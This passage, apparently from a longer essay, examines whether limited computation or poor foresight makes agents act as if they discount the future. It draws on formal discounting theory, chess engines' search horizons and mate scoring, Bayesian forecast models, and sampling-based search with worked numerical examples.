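This is exactly an exponential discount function. At this risk, the first week of lessons gains him about 1,200 utils on average, still far more than he gives up to take them. Later lessons gain him less, because he has fewer losses left to correct, and he gives up more to take them, because a better player loses more by not playing. With the figures above, he should stop taking lessons after about 190 weeks and play for the rest of his life. If his risk of dying were 20 percent a year, he should stop after about 70 weeks.

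Both commenters accepted that a risk of death can have this effect on someone with no pure time preference. But the risk doesn't depend on computation. A faster thinker would work out the number of lessons sooner but get the same answer, so more computing power doesn't reduce this kind of discounting. Tyler agreed that more resources help with some problems and not with others.

The opponent then changed the example again. Now the player doesn't die, but about every six months he suffers a small stroke that turns 5 percent of his wins into losses. About once a year he has an insight that turns 10 percent of his losses into wins. The opponent guessed that this kind of uncertainty would not justify discounting, but had not done the calculation. If w is the share of games he wins, its expected change per year is

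−0.1w + 0.1(1 − w) = 0.1 − 0.2w

This is zero when w is one half, so in the long run he can expect to win as many games as he loses. Any advantage he has above one half shrinks by about 18 percent a year, including the advantage he gains from lessons. A week of lessons is therefore worth only a finite amount, about 310 utils for the first week, and he should treat its benefits much as someone who discounts the future would. This has little to do with not knowing when the strokes will come, because his skill would fade in much the same way if he knew the dates.

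### A horizon that moves with the agent

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, provide a way to state the dispute formally. Their agents act in steps and try to collect as much reward as possible, and the weight of a reward may depend both on when it arrives and on when the agent is deciding. Let D(s, t) be the weight that an agent deciding at step s gives to a reward at step t. An agent with a moving horizon of H steps uses

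D(s, t) = 1 if t − s is less than H

D(s, t) = 0 otherwise

The agent gives equal weight to everything inside the horizon and no weight to anything beyond it. Lattimore and Hutter list this rule among the common discount functions, alongside the exponential and hyperbolic ones, and mention fixed-depth minimax search in game programs as a common use of it. So when Tyler classified a cut-off search as discounting, he was using the term as specialists also do.

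The rule fits only a program whose evaluation gives no credit for returns beyond the horizon. Most evaluations credit some fraction k of a return before it arrives, so the weight beyond the horizon is k instead of zero. This fraction depends on the kind of return. Suppose two sacrifices each bring a return at ply 9, one through an attack on an exposed king and the other through a slow pawn advance. An evaluation with a term for king safety may credit most of the first return and almost none of the second. A discount function would give both the same weight because they arrive at the same time.

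An agent with a moving horizon may know exactly what lies beyond it and give it no weight, whereas a chess program would take later positions into account if it had calculated that far. The formal model is useful because the two can make the same choice in a given position, but they respond differently when something changes.

### The agent that never collects

Lattimore and Hutter give a simple example of how badly a moving horizon can work. At each step, the agent can either wait or collect a reward, and it can collect only once. The reward is 1/2 at the first step, 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third, and so on, always rising but never reaching 1.

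Suppose the agent's horizon is two steps, so that it considers only the present step and the next. At the first step it compares 1/2 now with 2/3 at the next step, and decides to wait for the 2/3. At the second step it compares 2/3 with 3/4 and decides to wait again. It does the same at every later step, so it waits forever and gets nothing.

An exponential discounter weighs each reward by γ^t, where t counts the steps from the start, beginning with zero. Collecting at step t is then worth

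γ^t × (t + 1) / (t + 2)

The example leaves γ open. With γ at 0.9, the values are:

| t | Reward | Value at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 2/3 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 3/4 | 0.6075 |
| 3 | 4/5 | 0.5832 |
| 4 | 5/6 | 0.5468 |

The discounter plans to collect at t = 2. At that step, waiting once more would raise the reward from 0.75 to 0.8, but the later reward is worth only 0.72 after discounting. The discounter therefore keeps to its plan and collects 0.75.

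A short horizon can cause too much delay. An agent with a moving horizon has no impatience inside the horizon, so it gives up a good reward for a slightly better one at the edge of what it considers. The edge keeps moving away, so the agent can keep waiting. People usually associate short-sightedness with the opposite mistake of grabbing what is available now, as a program does when it takes a poisoned pawn.

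Looking further ahead does not help here. An agent with a moving horizon of 100 steps plans to collect at the hundredth step, but at each step it postpones collecting by one more step, so it never collects. Among agents with a moving horizon, only the one that considers just the present step earns anything, because it takes 1/2 at once. Tyler's expectation that agents act more in the interest of their future as their resources grow does not hold in this environment.

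An agent with no discounting and no horizon also has trouble, because waiting always increases the reward and so no step is the best one to collect it. The go player who never stops taking lessons has a similar problem. Lattimore and Hutter exclude such cases by assuming that the value of the rewards still to come shrinks towards zero. A deadline also solves the problem. If the offer ended after ten steps, the agent with the two-step horizon would wait until the tenth, see that nothing followed, and collect 10/11.

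### Which discount functions are time-consistent?

The agent that never collects keeps dropping its plan although nothing unexpected happens, so it is time-inconsistent. The central theorem of Lattimore and Hutter states exactly which discount functions avoid this in every possible environment. A discount function is time-consistent if and only if

D(s, t) = α × D(1, t)

for every step t from s onwards. The number α may be different for each s, but it has to be the same for every t. In other words, when the agent looks at the remaining future from a later step, all its weights must have grown or shrunk by the same factor.

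One half of the proof is that multiplying every weight by the same positive number multiplies the value of every plan by that number, so the best plan stays the best. For the other half, suppose that the weights of two dates do not change by the same factor. Then there are two rewards, one on each date, such that the agent prefers one now and the other later. For example, at the start, the agent with the two-step horizon gives full weight to step 2 and none to step 3. If it can have either 0.6 at step 2 or 0.7 at step 3, it plans to take the 0.6. One step later, both dates have full weight, so it waits for the 0.7.

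The table applies the test to four discount functions. The hyperbolic one is D(t) = 1 / (1 + αt), with α = 0.2.

| Discount function | Weights of steps 2, 3 and 4 at step 1 | The same weights at step 2 | Same factor for all? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving horizon of two steps | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 0 | No |
| Fixed lifetime ending after step 3 | 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 0 | Yes |
| Exponential, factor 0.9 | 0.9, 0.81, 0.729 | 1, 0.9, 0.81 | Yes |
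| Hyperbolic | 0.83, 0.71, 0.63 | 1, 0.83, 0.71 | No |

A fixed lifetime and a moving horizon both cut off the future abruptly, but a fixed lifetime ends on a set date, while a moving horizon is always the same number of steps away. *Some Common Confusions about Hyperbolic Discounting* likewise distinguishes the date of a reward from its delay, and describes attaching weights to dates as the key feature of exponential discounting.

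If the weights depend only on the delay, exponential discounting is the only time-consistent form. The economist Robert Strotz showed this in 1955, and it follows from the theorem. Moving one step forward in time shifts every weight by one place, and the shifted weights are a rescaled copy of the old ones only if each weight is the same fraction of the one before it.

The opponent on LessWrong used a similar argument about the value of a human life. They accepted that saving a life one year after the decision should be worth the same whether people decide today or in a hundred years. Together with a demand for consistent preferences, this implies exponential discounting, but it does not determine the rate. Concluding that the rate should be zero requires a further moral principle, which the opponent rejected. *A Derivation of Exponential Temporal Discounting from Temporal Neutrality* also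 reaches the exponential form from a principle of neutrality about time. So consistency is a reason to reject moving horizons, but it does not settle whether to discount at a constant rate or not at all.

Lattimore and Hutter also proved a limit on how much an agent can lose through inconsistency, judged by its weights at the start. The limit depends on how much those weights shift from each step to the next. Rounding errors in exponential discounting, for instance, shift the weights too little to cause serious losses. But each time a moving horizon advances, one more date goes from no weight to full weight. That shift is as large as the biggest reward the model allows, so the limit doesn't rule out serious losses.

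### Do game programs break their plans?

Lattimore and Hutter remark that serious time inconsistency seems rare in game-playing agents, presumably because few strategic games reward waiting as their example does. They did not count cases, and older chess programs are an exception. In Berliner's bishop example, the program expects Black to take an offered pawn and plans to retreat its bishop afterwards. Black takes the pawn, but the program then gives up a rook instead of retreating the bishop. This is time inconsistency, because nothing unexpected has happened on the board. The program changed its plan because its new search reached further than the last, not because waiting brought a growing reward.

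Chess programs come closest to the agent that never collects when they have a winning position. Suppose a program playing White can force mate in three plies and searches five. It could also make a pointless move first and then deliver the same mate at ply 5. If it scores every forced mate equally, the two lines tie, and it may well choose the pointless move. It faces the same choice on its next turn, so it may never deliver the mate, even though one is always within its search.

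A deadline eventually helps the program, as it did the agent with ten steps. Once the 50-move limit is within the search's range, pointless moves lead to a draw and only the real mate still wins. But this works only if the search accounts for the limit, and the program still wins very slowly.

Programmers therefore subtract the number of plies to a forced mate from its score. Stockfish, for example, starts from 32,000, so a mate in three plies scores 31,997 and one in five scores 31,995. The program then prefers the quicker mate and makes progress on every move. When it is losing, the same rule makes it hold out as long as possible.

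Tyler cited this preference as proof that chess computers do discount, since they prefer mate in 20 moves to mate in 100. The preference resembles discounting in that a later win gets a lower score, but it only breaks ties between wins. A mate 101 plies away still scores 31,899, far more than any possible total of material, so the program would give up any number of pieces for it. With real discounting, at a factor of 0.9 per ply and with the king at Shannon's value of 200, the same mate would be worth about 0.005 pawns, and the program would choose to win a pawn now instead. The programmer adds the preference for quick mates to make sure that the program wins at all, not because a later win is less valuable.

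Endgame databases can cause the same problem. If a database stores only whether a position is won, drawn or lost, every winning move looks equally good and the program may make no progress. Engines therefore also use tables that give the distance to the next capture or pawn move, either of which resets the 50-move count.

Leela needed a different solution because its network estimates results instead of calculating mates. In a completely won position, nearly every sensible move has an estimated value close to 1. The differences between these values are often smaller than the network's errors, so Leela used to play aimlessly and sometimes gave away pieces for no reason. It usually still won, but took far longer than necessary.

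In 2020, Leela's developers added a third output to its network, alongside the policy and the value, to estimate how much longer the game will last. Leela's search uses this estimate to give a small bonus to moves that should shorten the game when it is clearly winning, or prolong the game when it is losing.

Leela's bonus comes a little closer to discounting than Stockfish's rule does. Stockfish compares forced mates that it has calculated, so it gives up no winning chances when it picks the quicker one. Leela compares estimates, and the bonus can make it choose a move with a slightly lower estimated chance of winning. The developers capped the bonus so that it can only outweigh small differences, but discounting has no such cap. With a factor of 0.99 per ply, a certain win in 40 plies is worth 0.67 and a 90 percent chance of winning in 10 plies is worth 0.81, so a discounter would accept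 a 10 percent risk of not winning to finish 30 plies sooner.

### How to tell a short search from a preference for the present

Tyler came to suspect that the disagreement was largely about how widely to use the term "temporal discounting". The opponent did not want to call a cut-off search "discounting", and a definition cannot prove either of them wrong. But a preference for the present and a short search lead to testable differences in behaviour.

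The table shows how three programs score the earlier rook sacrifice, a loss of 5 at ply 2, compared with a quiet move worth zero. The first program searches 5 plies and the second searches 20, and both count only material and mate, without discounting. The third can search as far as necessary but multiplies every gain and loss by 0.9 for each ply of delay.

| What White gets in return | 5-ply search | 20-ply search | Discounter |
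|---|---|---|---|
| Queen at ply 7 | −5 | +4 | +0.25 |
| Queen at ply 9 | −5 | +4 | −0.56 |
| Mate at ply 9, worth 200 | −5 | +195 | +73.4 |

The 5-ply program and the discounter both refuse in the second row, so you can't tell them apart from that row alone. The discounter accepts in the other two rows, where the queen comes two plies sooner or the return is large enough. The 5-ply program refuses in all three, however large the return.

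The two programs also respond differently to more computing power. If you let the 5-ply program search 20 plies, it accepts all three sacrifices. The discounter has already calculated everything that matters, so on a faster computer it still refuses the queen at ply 9. Tyler's warning against writing discounting into an agent's goals was partly practical, because upgrading the computer would not remove the discounting. Like the 5-ply program, Gabaix and Laibson's agents, who are patient but see the future unclearly, would act more patiently with better information, though their as-if discounting reduces the weight of later rewards gradually instead of cutting them off at a fixed depth.

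A better evaluation can also make the 5-ply program accept without searching deeper, but a more accurate forecast would not change the discounter's choice, because its forecast already includes winning the queen.

For agents that may not live to collect a reward, Tyler suggested changing the risk. If somebody moves to a safer life and begins to plan further ahead, their discounting was at least partly a response to danger. If it stays the same, it is probably part of what they value. A reply in the discussion objected that the first result does not rule out a preference for the present, because a rational agent who has one would respond to the risk as well. Let h be the yearly risk of death and δ the yearly factor that comes from pure time preference. A reward one year away then has the weight

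(1 − h) × δ

With a risk of 5 percent and δ at 0.97, the weight is about 0.92. If the risk falls to 1 percent, the weight rises to about 0.96. The agent has become more patient, but its preference for the present has not changed. That preference is the discounting that would remain if the risk were zero, in this case 3 percent a year. Tyler similarly wrote that mortality, ageing and uncertainty should together produce a predictable curve, and that any departure from it would reveal a real preference. This test requires quite an accurate curve, which is hard to establish for people and animals.

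The 5-ply program would not react to a change in risk. If there were some chance after each move that the game would be stopped and decided on material, a far-sighted player would become more reluctant to sacrifice. The program would reject the sacrifice with or without this risk, because its calculation includes neither the sacrifice's later return nor the chance of losing it.

The agent with the two-step horizon and a chess program also differ in whether they have reason to commit themselves to a plan in advance. Lattimore and Hutter note that an agent which knows it will become short-sighted may gain by giving up some reward to do so. At the first step, the agent with the two-step horizon would give up a reward of up to 2/3 for a device that forces it to collect at the second, because otherwise it gets nothing. A chess program has no such reason to commit itself. Its next search will start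 two plies further on and will usually evaluate the position better than the current search does, so committing now would fix a plan based on worse information. In Berliner's example, commitment would have saved a rook, but nothing in the first search could have shown this.

These tests can show that an agent's refusal comes from its limits, but not which limit is responsible. Adding a small search makes Leela play most of the winning moves that its network had found and then dropped. By the test of more computing power, this looks like short-sightedness, but the network had dropped those moves because its last layers favoured safe play. To show that a short horizon is the cause, you would also have to move the return from one side of the horizon to the other, keep everything else the same, and see whether the choice changes at that point.

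## When does uncertainty about the future make a patient agent act impatiently?

A chess program with a short search ignores whatever lies beyond that search. Other agents look far ahead but predict distant events less accurately than near ones. An agent that knows its distant forecasts are poor may give them less weight and take a small reward now instead of a larger one later, even though it is perfectly patient.

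### People who picture the future poorly

Economists had this idea long before they modeled it. In *The Positive Theory of Capital* (1889), the Austrian economist Eugen von Boehm-Bawerk argued that people undervalue future pleasures and pains, and gave three causes. People imagine their future wants incompletely, so they overlook some of them when deciding what to do. They also have weak wills, and choose a pleasure now knowing they will regret it. Finally, life is short and uncertain, though he thought this mattered little over short periods. He thought the chance of dying first would not make a healthy middle-aged man value £100 due next year a penny less.

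People who imagine the future incompletely act as if they discounted it, while weakness of will looks more like a real preference for the present. But Boehm-Bawerk was not sure the two were separate. He thought psychologists might find that a present feeling outweighs a future one only because the person does not imagine the future feeling vividly enough.

He treated uncertainty about the goods themselves separately. A lottery ticket with one chance in 100 of winning £100 is worth about £1. The deduction from £100 depends on the odds and would be the same whether the draw was today or next month. Uncertainty can resemble discounting only if it increases with delay.

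Pigou blamed a defective "telescopic faculty" and offered evidence for it. In the passage that Gabaix and Laibson quote, he argues that past pleasures shrink with distance just as future ones do, except that we tend to forget the unpleasant parts. Impatience cannot explain why past pleasures shrink, because nobody can prefer to have them sooner. The argument makes poor foresight plausible but doesn't rule out that people are also impatient.

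### Spending effort on the future

Boehm-Bawerk allowed that people may picture the future poorly because they don't make the effort. Becker and Mulligan (1997), in *The Endogenous Determination of Time Preference*, modelled consumers who can make an effort to discount future utility less. How patient they become depends on wealth, risk of dying, addictions and uncertainty, among other things. Galperti and Strulovici (2015), in *Anticipations and Endogenous Present Bias*, mention education as an example of such effort.

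A small example with made-up numbers shows why wealth could matter. Suppose that an effort costing S utils gives the future a weight of

1 − 0.5 / (1 + S)

With no effort, the weight is one half. A person whose future is worth V utils does best by choosing the effort S that maximizes V times the weight, minus S. For a future worth 8 utils, the best effort is 1, which raises the weight to 0.75. For a future worth 32 utils, the best effort is 3 and the weight is 0.875, so a person with a better future becomes more patient. But if that person had only a one in four chance of living to enjoy it, their best effort would fall to 1, the same as for a future worth 8 utils.

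One weakness of the example is that the person already needs to know roughly what their future is worth to decide how much effort to put into working that out.

Becker and Mulligan describe the result of the effort as a change in time preference, while Gabaix and Laibson keep the agent's preferences fixed and change only what it knows.

### A noisy forecast and a prior

Their patient agent knows the value u of a reward that is available now, but for a reward t steps away it has to simulate what the reward will be like. This gives it a forecast

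s = u + error

The error is zero on average, and its variance v(t), a measure of how widely the errors spread, grows with the delay. The agent also has a prior with mean µ and variance σ², which represents its general knowledge of how rewards of this kind turn out. Errors and rewards are both normally distributed.

Bayes' rule says how to combine the two. The forecast and the prior each count in inverse proportion to their variance, so the agent's best estimate of the reward is

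µ + D(t) × (s − µ)

with

D(t) = σ² / (σ² + v(t))

If each step of delay adds an independent error of the same size, v(t) grows in proportion to t. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by σ² then gives

D(t) = 1 / (1 + αt)

where α is the error variance per step divided by the variance of the prior. This is the hyperbolic discount function, which here comes entirely from poor forecasting.

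Suppose the prior has a mean of zero and a variance of 100, and each step adds an error variance of 25, so that α is 0.25. A reward worth 10 that is four steps away has a weight D(4) of one half, so the agent values it at 5 on average. If the agent can have 6 now instead, it will wait only if its forecast of the later reward exceeds 12, which has a probability of 42 percent.

The agent is right to halve a forecast of 10, even though its forecasts are correct on average. Rewards as large as 10 are less common than ordinary ones, so many forecasts of 10 are overestimates of ordinary rewards. The rewards that the agent forecasts at 10 have an average true value of 5, so 5 is the best estimate it can make with what it knows. An observer who knows that this particular reward is worth 10 will still see the agent value it at half that.

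Gabaix and Laibson prove that a researcher who knew the true values and fitted a standard discounting model to the agent's choices would recover exactly D(t), and could easily mistake it for a preference. Frederick and colleagues describe a similar problem in real studies. They think doubts about payment, inflation and expected changes in wealth may explain all of the discounting in some experiments.

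The agent acts impatiently only because it allows for errors in its forecasts. An agent that took the same forecasts at face value would value the reward at 10 on average and wait for it 66 percent of the time. It would do better with this reward but worse overall, because it would also wait for many distant rewards that only seemed worth waiting for.

### Distant rewards that look too good

The agent's estimates of uncertain rewards move towards the prior mean, which so far has been zero. The table shows the agent's average estimate of three events when the prior mean is 1 and α is 0.1, following an example from Gabaix and Laibson.

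| Delay in steps | True value 3 | True value 0.5 | True value −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0.5 | −1 |
| 10 | 2 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 30 | 1.5 | 0.88 | 0.5 |
| 90 | 1.2 | 0.95 | 0.8 |

The event worth 3 loses value with distance, as under ordinary discounting. The event worth 0.5 gains value, which Gabaix and Laibson call anti-discounting. The harmful event seems neutral ten steps away and attractive beyond that.

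A high enough prior mean can make the agent too patient. Suppose α is 0.25, as in the earlier case, and rewards of this kind average 8. If a reward four steps away is worth 4, the agent values it at 6 and on average turns down an immediate reward of 5 to wait for it.

Gabaix and Laibson expect the prior mean to be close to zero in most situations, because good and bad events are both common and even a pleasant option may be worth nothing once you subtract what you have to give up for it. That seems reasonable as a general rule, but it will not hold for an agent that has nearly always gained by waiting. Boehm-Bawerk noticed that some people instead overvalue the future, and he attributed this to temperament and mood.

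Losses can shrink too, and this also looks like impatience. In the pothole example, Gabaix and Laibson assume that the average pothole costs the driver 1 util, that potholes vary little (σ² is 1), and that the driver sees them poorly from a distance (v is 9). The forecast therefore gets a weight of only 0.1. Swerving costs 2 utils, and this pothole will cost 4. On average the driver estimates the damage at

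−1 + 0.1 × (−4 + 1) = −1.3

and drives on.

### How fast the errors grow

The hyperbolic curve depends on the error variance growing in proportion to delay. The next table shows other possibilities, with the sizes chosen so that the first three give a weight of 0.5 at four steps.

| Error variance | 1 step | 4 steps | 8 steps | 16 steps | Discounting it resembles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same for every future reward | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Present against everything later |
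| In proportion to delay | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.2 | Hyperbolic |
| Growing exponentially | 0.84 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.06 | Exponential |
| None up to step 4, unlimited after | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Moving horizon |

At any delay t, the discount rate is the speed at which the error variance v(t) grows, divided by σ² + v(t). The rate therefore falls with delay whenever the variance grows at a steady or slowing pace. Exponential discounting requires a constant rate, so the variance has to grow faster and faster, and Gabaix and Laibson call the assumptions needed for this "heroic". Hyperbolic discounting needs less special assumptions, but nobody has shown that the one it makes about errors holds in general.

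The top row resembles a pattern Boehm-Bawerk described. He thought that people may distinguish sharply between a pleasure available now and a later one, yet treat two distant dates almost or exactly alike. He attributed this to weakness of will, but the same pattern would arise if people saw the present clearly and all future dates equally poorly.

An agent can also foresee the future more clearly in some tasks than in others. Gabaix and Laibson cite a 2015 study by Tommy Blanchard and Benjamin Hayden, in which monkeys chose between rewards on a computer screen. The monkeys seemed to discount later rewards by 10 percent per second in an abstract choice task, but showed very little discounting when the researchers presented a similar choice as a search for food. A poor understanding of the abstract task would explain this difference, but a fixed preference for earlier rewards would not.

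### Changing a plan without wanting to be bound by it

An agent that combines forecasts with a prior can change its mind in the same way as a hyperbolic discounter. Suppose the earlier rewards of 6 and 10 now arrive at steps 20 and 24, again with α at 0.25 and a prior mean of zero. At the start, the agent values them on average at 1 and 1.43, and it picks the 10 with a probability of 53 percent. At step 20, the 6 is available immediately and the 10 is worth 5 on average, so the agent now picks the 6 with a probability of 58 percent.

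A hyperbolic discounter that foresaw this change would pay for a device that forced it to wait. Gabaix and Laibson's agent would not, because it expects to know more at step 20 than it does now. Suppose both rewards are drawn at random from the prior. The agent gains 2.2 utils on average if it has to choose at the start and 4.9 if it chooses at step 20, close to the 5.6 it would gain with perfect foresight. It would therefore lose more than half of its expected gain by committing at the start.

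In this case, though, the device would have helped by raising the chance of getting the reward of 10 from 42 to 53 percent. Only somebody who already knows both values can tell this, because to the agent the pair looks like many others in which the later reward is worse.

An agent may show no interest in commitment devices because it has poor foresight, or because it is a hyperbolic discounter that fails to foresee its own change of mind. To tell these apart, Gabaix and Laibson suggest watching what happens as the agent gains experience. A discounter may learn that it has a self-control problem and start to limit its own choices, as when someone deletes a chess app because he plays too much. An agent with poor foresight makes better forecasts as it learns, so its α falls and it acts more patiently, but it still doesn't want to limit its choices.

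### Thinking of only part of the future

The forecasting errors in this model have no stated origin. Gabaix and Laibson therefore add a version in which they come from a limit on thinking. The value of a future event is now the sum of N separate parts, and the agent has time to work out only n of them. It leaves the others at their average, which is zero. Since it notices only n out of N parts, on average it responds to a fraction

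D = n / N

of the event's true value. This is close to Boehm-Bawerk's remark about wants that never come to mind.

Suppose an event has 20 parts, working out one part t steps ahead takes t steps of thought, and the agent has 40 steps of thought in all. It can work out all 20 parts of an event two steps ahead, but only ten parts at four steps and five at eight, so the weights are 1, 0.5 and 0.25. With 80 steps of thought, it can work out every part of an event up to four steps ahead, and the weight at eight steps rises to 0.5. In this model, Tyler is right that an agent with fewer resources discounts more.

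But the result depends on distant events taking more thought. If each part of an event took the same effort to work out at any distance, the agent would consider equally many parts of every future event. All future rewards would then have the same weight, and extra capacity would raise that weight without making the agent look further ahead. Gabaix and Laibson say they have no evidence yet on how much effort people need to work out future events.

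The agent can also choose how much thought to give each event. If a more accurate estimate is equally useful however far away the event is, but takes more work for distant events, it is often best to spend less total effort on the distant ones. Someone who hardly thinks about the distant future may therefore be making sensible use of limited mental capacity, although to others they seem not to care about it.

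### Measuring time by changes in memory

*Memory shapes time perception and intertemporal choices* (Ortega and Tishby, 2016) also derives discounting from an agent's limits, but it measures time by the amount of information that changes in the agent's memory. By this measure, an experience that teaches the agent nothing takes no time.

Ortega and Tishby simulated agents playing a slot machine with two levers, each with its own probability of paying out. The agents differed in what they knew or assumed about the machine. For each agent, Ortega and Tishby calculated how much the past helps to predict the future. In their model, an agent can respond to future rewards only in proportion to this predictive information.

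The discount function follows from comparing how fast winnings and predictive information grow. Expected winnings grow in proportion to the number of rounds, at about half a win per round. For an agent that has to learn two unknown probabilities, predictive information grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, and each further unit takes about 1.9 times as many rounds as the last. Measured by the memory clock, winnings therefore arrive faster and faster, while the agent's response to them grows steadily. The discount weights must fall exponentially to reconcile the two.

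The curves they fitted can also convert the weights from the memory clock back to ordinary rounds, which changes the type of discounting.

| Agent | What it knows or assumes | Discounting by the memory clock | The same weights after z rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informed | Knows both probabilities | Weight is always zero | Always zero |
| Finite | Each probability is either 1/4 or 3/4 | Linear | 0.23 × e^(−0.057z), exponential |
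| Parametric | Each probability can be anything from 0 to 1 | Exponential | 0.27 / (1 + 0.088z), hyperbolic |
| Nonparametric | The machine changes with every win and loss | Hyperbolic | 0.44 / z^0.37, a slower decline |

Whether an agent counts as an exponential or a hyperbolic discounter can thus depend on how time is measured. The figures come from agents that pulled the levers at random, and Ortega and Tishby treat the figures as lower limits for agents that use what they learn.

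The informed agent in Ortega and Tishby's model always plays the better lever, so its choices cannot be improved. Its weight for future rewards is still zero, because nothing it experiences changes its memory, so a low weight need not mean impatience. In Gabaix and Laibson's model, a fully informed agent has a weight of 1 at every delay. Limits on prediction shape the discount function in both models, but the two give opposite weights to an agent without those limits. Ortega and Tishby's weights measure how much an agent's behaviour draws on its memory. As z grows, they also reach further into both the past and the future, so they do not compare a reward tomorrow with one next month for an agent deciding today. For both reasons, their result gives little support to the idea that a poorly informed agent prefers earlier rewards.

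### Why a chess search takes deep values at face value

Within its depth limit, a standard chess search counts a queen won at ply 19 as much as one won at ply 7. An agent like Gabaix and Laibson's would trust the later gain less if the agent's forecasts became less reliable with depth.

Uncertainty about the future gives a chess program no general reason to value material less because it is won deeper in the search. The rules of chess determine exactly which position follows from a given sequence of moves, at ply 19 as much as at ply 5. The evaluation function can misjudge that position, but there is no general reason to expect more errors just because the position is deeper. The opponent may not play the expected move, but minimax already assumes the reply that scores worst for the program. The most important uncertainty is about what happens after the search stops.

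Even if a program did shrink its leaf values, it would usually play the same move, because all leaf positions in a fixed-depth search lie equally far ahead. Halving every value in the small tree at the start would give moves A, B and C scores of +0.5, −3.5 and −3, and the program would still play A. Shrinking can change the choice only when some values are less reliable than others, for example because some lines are longer. Error-minimizing minimax, the method that Zuckerman and colleagues tested, accounts for such differences.

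The two kinds of agent therefore refuse a sacrifice for different reasons. Suppose that an agent gives up a rook at ply 2 to win a queen at ply 7, and that it forecasts the loss and the gain separately with α at 0.25 and a prior mean of zero. It values the sacrifice on average at

−5 / 1.5 + 9 / 2.75 = −0.06

and narrowly prefers a quiet move worth zero. It has foreseen the queen but doesn't trust its forecast enough. If better forecasting halves α, the estimate rises to +0.8 and the agent usually accepts. A more precise count would not change the choice of a five-ply program that counts only material, because its search stops before White wins the queen.

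Tyler's claim fits the forecasting agent better than it fits his own example, the chess program. If the prior mean is low and forecast errors grow with delay, each improvement in the agent's forecasts makes it act a little more patiently at every delay.

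## Must an agent with little computation look only a short way ahead?

A chess program that considers every legal move runs out of time after a few plies. A program with the same computing power could look much further ahead if it considered only a few moves in each position. How far a program looks ahead therefore depends on its search method as well as its computing power.

If a program considers b moves in each position, a search of d plies takes

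b + b² + … + b^d

positions. The table shows how many complete plies fit into two budgets. An average of 1.5 moves means that the program considers one move in half of the positions and two in the other half.

| Moves considered per position | Plies with 1,000 positions | Plies with 10,000 positions |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 5 | 8 |
| 1.5 | 14 | 20 |

Considering all 30 moves at each ply to a depth of 14 plies would mean examining about 5 × 10^20 positions. If the program can examine only about 1,000, even ideal alpha-beta pruning lets it search only three plies. Two programs on the same computer can thus search to different depths, one looking two plies ahead and the other 14. When Tyler infers a short horizon from limited resources, he assumes something about how the agent searches.

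### Berliner's narrow search

CAPS-II, the program from Berliner's thesis, regularly searched ten plies deep, about twice as far as the best programs of its day. Berliner objected to programs that find good moves by trying everything. He wanted a program to pick moves using its knowledge of chess, and to search only to check them.

When a line of play turned out badly, CAPS-II's Causality Facility worked out what had caused the loss, and the program then looked only for moves that might prevent it. For example, if a bishop wins a rook along a diagonal, the defender can move the rook, guard it, block the diagonal or capture the bishop, and most other legal moves are irrelevant.

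CAPS-II did well on problems that test tactical skill in humans, including some with long solutions. But it sometimes missed short solutions, which is the main risk of a narrow search. If a program has a 95 percent chance of considering the right move at each ply, independently of the other plies, it has only about a 60 percent chance of considering every right move in a ten-ply line.

### Traps that a sampling search misses

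Another way to use limited computation is to sample possible lines of play. UCT, an early form of the Monte Carlo tree search that Leela uses, also values a move by its average result so far. Given unlimited time, its values approach those of minimax.

Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman (2010), in *On Adversarial Search Spaces and Sampling-Based Planning*, tested whether UCT detects traps in chess. They call a position a level-k trap if a player has just made a mistake that lets the opponent force a win within k plies. A minimax search of k + 1 plies from the position before the mistake always finds the trap.

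Such traps are common. In 200 grandmaster games, about 12 percent of the positions after 47 plies contained a move into a trap of level 5 or less. The grandmasters usually avoided these moves, but a program has to detect the traps to do the same.

The researchers let UCT examine as many positions as minimax needs to find the trap. In the next table, −1 is a certain loss and +1 a certain win, so the correct value of every trap move is −1. Each row comes from a single position.

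| Level of the trap | UCT's value for its preferred move | UCT's value for the trap move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.083 | −0.250 |
| 3 | +0.020 | −0.012 |
| 5 | −0.056 | −0.066 |
| 7 | +0.011 | +0.004 |

At levels 5 and 7, UCT rated a losing move almost as highly as the move it ranked best. The researchers then started UCT inside the trap, so that every sample passed through it, and let it examine ten times as many positions as minimax needs. UCT soon identified the level-3 trap as lost. At level 5 it still valued the position above −0.15, and at level 7 it found the forced win in some runs but not others.

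Averaging helps to explain this. If one of 30 replies wins for the opponent and the others lead to level positions, minimax values the position at −1, but an average over all the replies gives −0.03. UCT should gradually concentrate on the winning reply. In a deeper trap, however, the value drops only after UCT has found the opponent's winning move at several turns.

UCT also did much of its searching too far ahead. In the level-7 trap, nearly 95 percent of its samples went deeper than seven plies, some as deep as 20. So an agent with little computation can look a long way ahead and still miss a loss a few moves away, which is the opposite of the short-sightedness in Tyler's example.

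These experiments used plain UCT, without the neural networks that guide programs like Leela. The weakness also depends on the game. In go, players win by surrounding territory, and sudden losses of this kind are rare. The first program to play at master level on a small go board used UCT. UCT also plays mancala, the family of games that includes kalah, about as well as minimax, according to *Trade-Offs in Sampling-Based Adversarial Planning*.

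### When should an agent plan deeply and narrowly?

Mastrogiuseppe and Moreno-Bote (2022), in *Deep imagination is a close to optimal policy for planning*, study this question in a setting without an opponent. Their agent makes a series of choices, like someone planning a holiday who chooses a country, then a city, then a museum. Each option is worth 1 with probability p, and otherwise has a negative value that makes the average zero. The agent can inspect only a limited number of options and must decide in advance which ones. It then follows the route with the highest total.

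Suppose half of the options at each step add 1 to the agent's score and the other half subtract 1, and the agent can inspect six options in total. If it inspects six options for the first step, it almost always finds a good one and gains 0.97 on average. If it inspects two first steps and two continuations of each, it gains 1.19 on average. If it inspects a single route six steps long, it gains nothing on average because it has no choice to make.

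In most of the conditions Mastrogiuseppe and Moreno-Bote examined, the best plan was to consider two options at each step and search as deep as the budget allowed. An agent with a large budget did even better by following two long routes that never branched after the first step. Each further step gives the agent another chance to gain, which adds more than a third or fourth option at the same step.

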